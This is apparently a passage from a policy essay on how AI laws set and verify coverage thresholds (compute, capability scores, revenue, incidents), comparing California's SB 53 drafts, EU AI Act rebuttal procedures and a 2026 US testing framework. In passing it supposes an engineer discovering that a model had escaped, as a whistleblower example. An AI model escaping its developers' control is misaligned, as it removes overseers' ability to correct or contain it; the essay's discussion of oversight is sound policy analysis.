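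AI laws would have a similar exchange rate if they counted effective compute, which adjusts a model's training compute for better algorithms. If an expert panel decides that a developer's methods are 1.8 times as efficient as those of a reference year, a run of 5 × 10^25 operations counts as 9 × 10^25, just below California's threshold. If the panel later revises its estimate to 2.2, the same run counts as 1.1 × 10^26, and the developer has new duties although its model hasn't changed. A legislature could follow Kyoto and apply revised factors only to models whose training starts after the revision.

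### Who can check the figures

*The Sociology of Quantification* (2018) observes that some numbers are easier to produce than others, and that some people have more say in producing them. The table applies this to the four units.

| Unit | What officials can see | What they lose sight of | Who produces the number | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The size of a training run, even before it starts | Methods, quality of data, use after release | The developer | Auditors with its records; cloud companies, roughly |
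| Capabilities | Results on chosen tasks | Abilities that nobody tests; who might misuse them | Test designers and evaluators | Someone with the model, the questions and enough money |
| Money | The company's size and resources | Nearly everything about its models | The company's accountants | Auditors, tax authorities, investors |
| Harms and incidents | Events that somebody noticed and reported | Undetected events; AI's part in ordinary crimes | Developers, staff and victims | Investigators with access to logs; courts |

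Anyone with the inputs can check a compute total with a calculator, but developers keep the inputs secret, even from each other. Outsiders learned that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations only because a co-founder chose to disclose it. Suppose an independent group estimates that a company's training run took 2 × 10^26 operations, with a possible error of a factor of three either way. The true figure could be anywhere from 7 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26, so the estimate can't show that the company crossed California's threshold of 10^26.

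A threshold set relative to the largest training run, such as a tenth of its compute, would be even worse. Only the developer of that run would know how much compute it used, so other developers couldn't tell whether the rule applied to them without help from officials.

A company challenging a capability score would want to see the questions, the model's answers and the marking. If the questions are secret, officials could show the company the model's answers after retiring the test, or let an independent panel mark them again. Either option would take time and leave the company unable to see some of the evidence.

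A company will dispute a capability score that is too high, because it brings new duties. A score that is too low can put other people at risk, such as patients at a hospital whose network the model could break into. They probably don't know about the test, and they lack the expertise and pre-release access to the model that they would need to challenge it. All four units have this imbalance to some degree, but it is worst for capability tests, because checking them takes the most skill and money. A law could give an independent evaluator the right to appeal against low scores.

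Revenue is the easiest figure to check, because accountants record it under rules that apply to every industry and courts have long experience with disputes over it. Accountants and courts have no comparable experience with spending on AI research. MacKenzie describes how accountants struggled to find a standard treatment for emission rights when these were a new kind of asset. "AI research and development" would be a new kind of expense, so for the first few years a threshold based on it would probably be nearly as hard to check as one based on compute.

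Incident counts are unusual because victims may have their own evidence, as Hugging Face did. Victims can also sue. But a hospital that loses its records to extortionists may never find out whether they used AI, and a small business may have no one who can investigate.

The count also depends on who feels safe to report. Under SB 53, both developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents, according to a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The Act's whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. Earlier drafts also protected contractors, but legislators removed that protection.

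The Act would therefore not protect an outside tester, or an engineer with no safety role, who found that a model had escaped. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of the law, but a near miss may not be a violation.

People also have to notice a number before they can challenge it. SB 53's implied value of a life drew less attention than its compute threshold, no doubt partly because nobody wrote it into the bill as a price.

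### Challenging a classification in Europe

The EU's AI Act lets a developer formally dispute a model's classification. Under Article 52, when a developer notifies the European Commission of a model above 10^25 operations, it can also argue that the model, because of its specific characteristics, exceptionally doesn't present systemic risks. The developer has to supply the evidence. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model keeps its classification. The developer can then take the Commission to the EU's courts.

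If the Commission designates a smaller model under Annex XIII, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give objective, detailed and new reasons.

These procedures are for arguments about one model. A developer who thinks the 10^25 threshold itself is wrong has to persuade the Commission to change it through a delegated act. This is a kind of regulation that the European Parliament or the Council of member states can block within three months, or six if they extend the period. The Commission can also use delegated acts to change the criteria in Annex XIII.

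People outside the industry have fewer options. A hospital worried about a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations can write to the scientific panel, but it has no right to a decision. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain that its developer has broken the Act, though they may not want to because they depend on the developer commercially.

Most of this remains untested. No company is publicly known to have won or lost a rebuttal, and the Commission isn't known to have designated any model below the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, which hasn't changed since the EU adopted the Act in 2024. The Commission's main enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August 2026. A rebuttal could also have taken place in private, because the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models but not the arguments about them.

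Developers may also have commercial reasons not to argue that their model falls short of the most advanced. The easiest way to show this is to show that it performs worse than those models, and few companies want to give the government evidence that customers should buy a competitor's product. A startup that trained one model with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP might accept the embarrassment, since it has the most to gain from avoiding the extra duties.

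### The updating power California dropped

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General adopt regulations redefining "large developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists factors the Attorney General would have had to consider, including whether a developer could tell before training that the rule would apply, how complicated it would be to work out, and whether anyone else could verify the answer. The Attorney General would also have had to consider thresholds in other laws and the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

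A good unit is simple, verifiable and known early. Compute does fairly well, though outsiders need access to records to verify a total. Revenue is simple and verifiable, but a company doesn't know next year's figure. A capability score isn't available early enough.

By September, legislators had replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology to the legislature. The first are due by 1 January 2027, so the procedure is still untested.

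The replacement is slower. Suppose the department recommends a threshold of 10^25 operations in January 2027, legislators agree that autumn, and the change takes effect in January 2028. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the threshold would need to be about 3.5 × 10^24 by then to cover the same abilities. An Attorney General could have acted sooner, but opponents had reason to worry about letting one elected official decide which companies the law covered.

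The Attorney General's power was also limited. The July text barred the Attorney General from adding developers with modest resources or those well behind the frontier. If such developers seemed dangerous, the Attorney General had to report to the legislature and propose a way to manage the risk. The Attorney General might have been able to keep the definition up to date for Anthropic and its rivals, but couldn't have extended it to a small company that had fine-tuned an open model.

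Other changes between July and September affected what outsiders can check. The July text required developers to describe how far others could reproduce their risk assessments, how much access outside testers had before release, and any limits on what those testers could disclose. The September text requires them to describe only the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The July text would also have had developers publish their assessments of risks from internal use. Now they send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. The compute threshold stayed the same, so anyone following only that number would have missed these changes.

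### A published threshold and an unpublished test

A crude numerical threshold can still be easier to challenge than expert judgement. When David Sacks objected to a threshold of 10^25 operations, he could argue his case in a short public post, and Anthropic's supporters could reply by pointing to the company-size condition. Neither side needed access to a model or a security clearance. If the draft had covered "models that experts consider dangerous", Sacks would have had to argue with the experts about each model separately.

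A fixed number also limits favouritism. In the interview with Florin, Porter says that rule-bound rigour "enforces a kind of equality", because nobody gets special treatment. Porter's example is a welfare system where a few officials decide who needs help. They may favour people like those around them without meaning harm, and applicants who seem different are likely to suffer. An AI regulator with wide discretion might go easy on a company whose staff it knows well, or be hard on one that has criticised the government.

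People can also answer official numbers with their own. *What's New with Numbers* (Mennicken and Espeland, 2019) describes activists who have used statistics to challenge national price indices and police figures. Britain's Radical Statistics Group has campaigned against the misuse of statistics since 1975. In AI, Epoch AI's compute estimates and the AI Incident Database give outsiders figures that don't come from a government or directly from a developer. But as Mennicken and Espeland point out, critics need reasonable numerical skill, and citizens often have to guess what an official figure leaves out.

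This defence applies better to the threshold itself than to its use in a particular case. Anyone can argue that 10^26 operations is too high, but very few people can show that a company exceeded it. Publishing even a rough range for each model, such as 3 × 10^25 to 10^26, would let outsiders check most classifications without revealing much about a developer's methods.

The federal government has gone furthest in the other direction. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open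 Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts these events. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

Without the framework, outsiders can't tell which unit the process uses, if any. A startup can't work out whether its next model will need testing. A company that has to delay a release may learn the reasons in private, but its competitors can't tell whether officials would treat them the same way. Researchers and Congress can't properly debate whether the standard is too strict. The courts may not help much either, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review.

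Publishing a detailed test for hacking ability could help attackers, as well as developers who want to train for it, and officials may rely on classified intelligence about threats. These are reasons to keep the test questions and the intelligence secret, but not the kinds of model the framework covers, the unit and threshold it uses, who makes the decision, or how a company can appeal.
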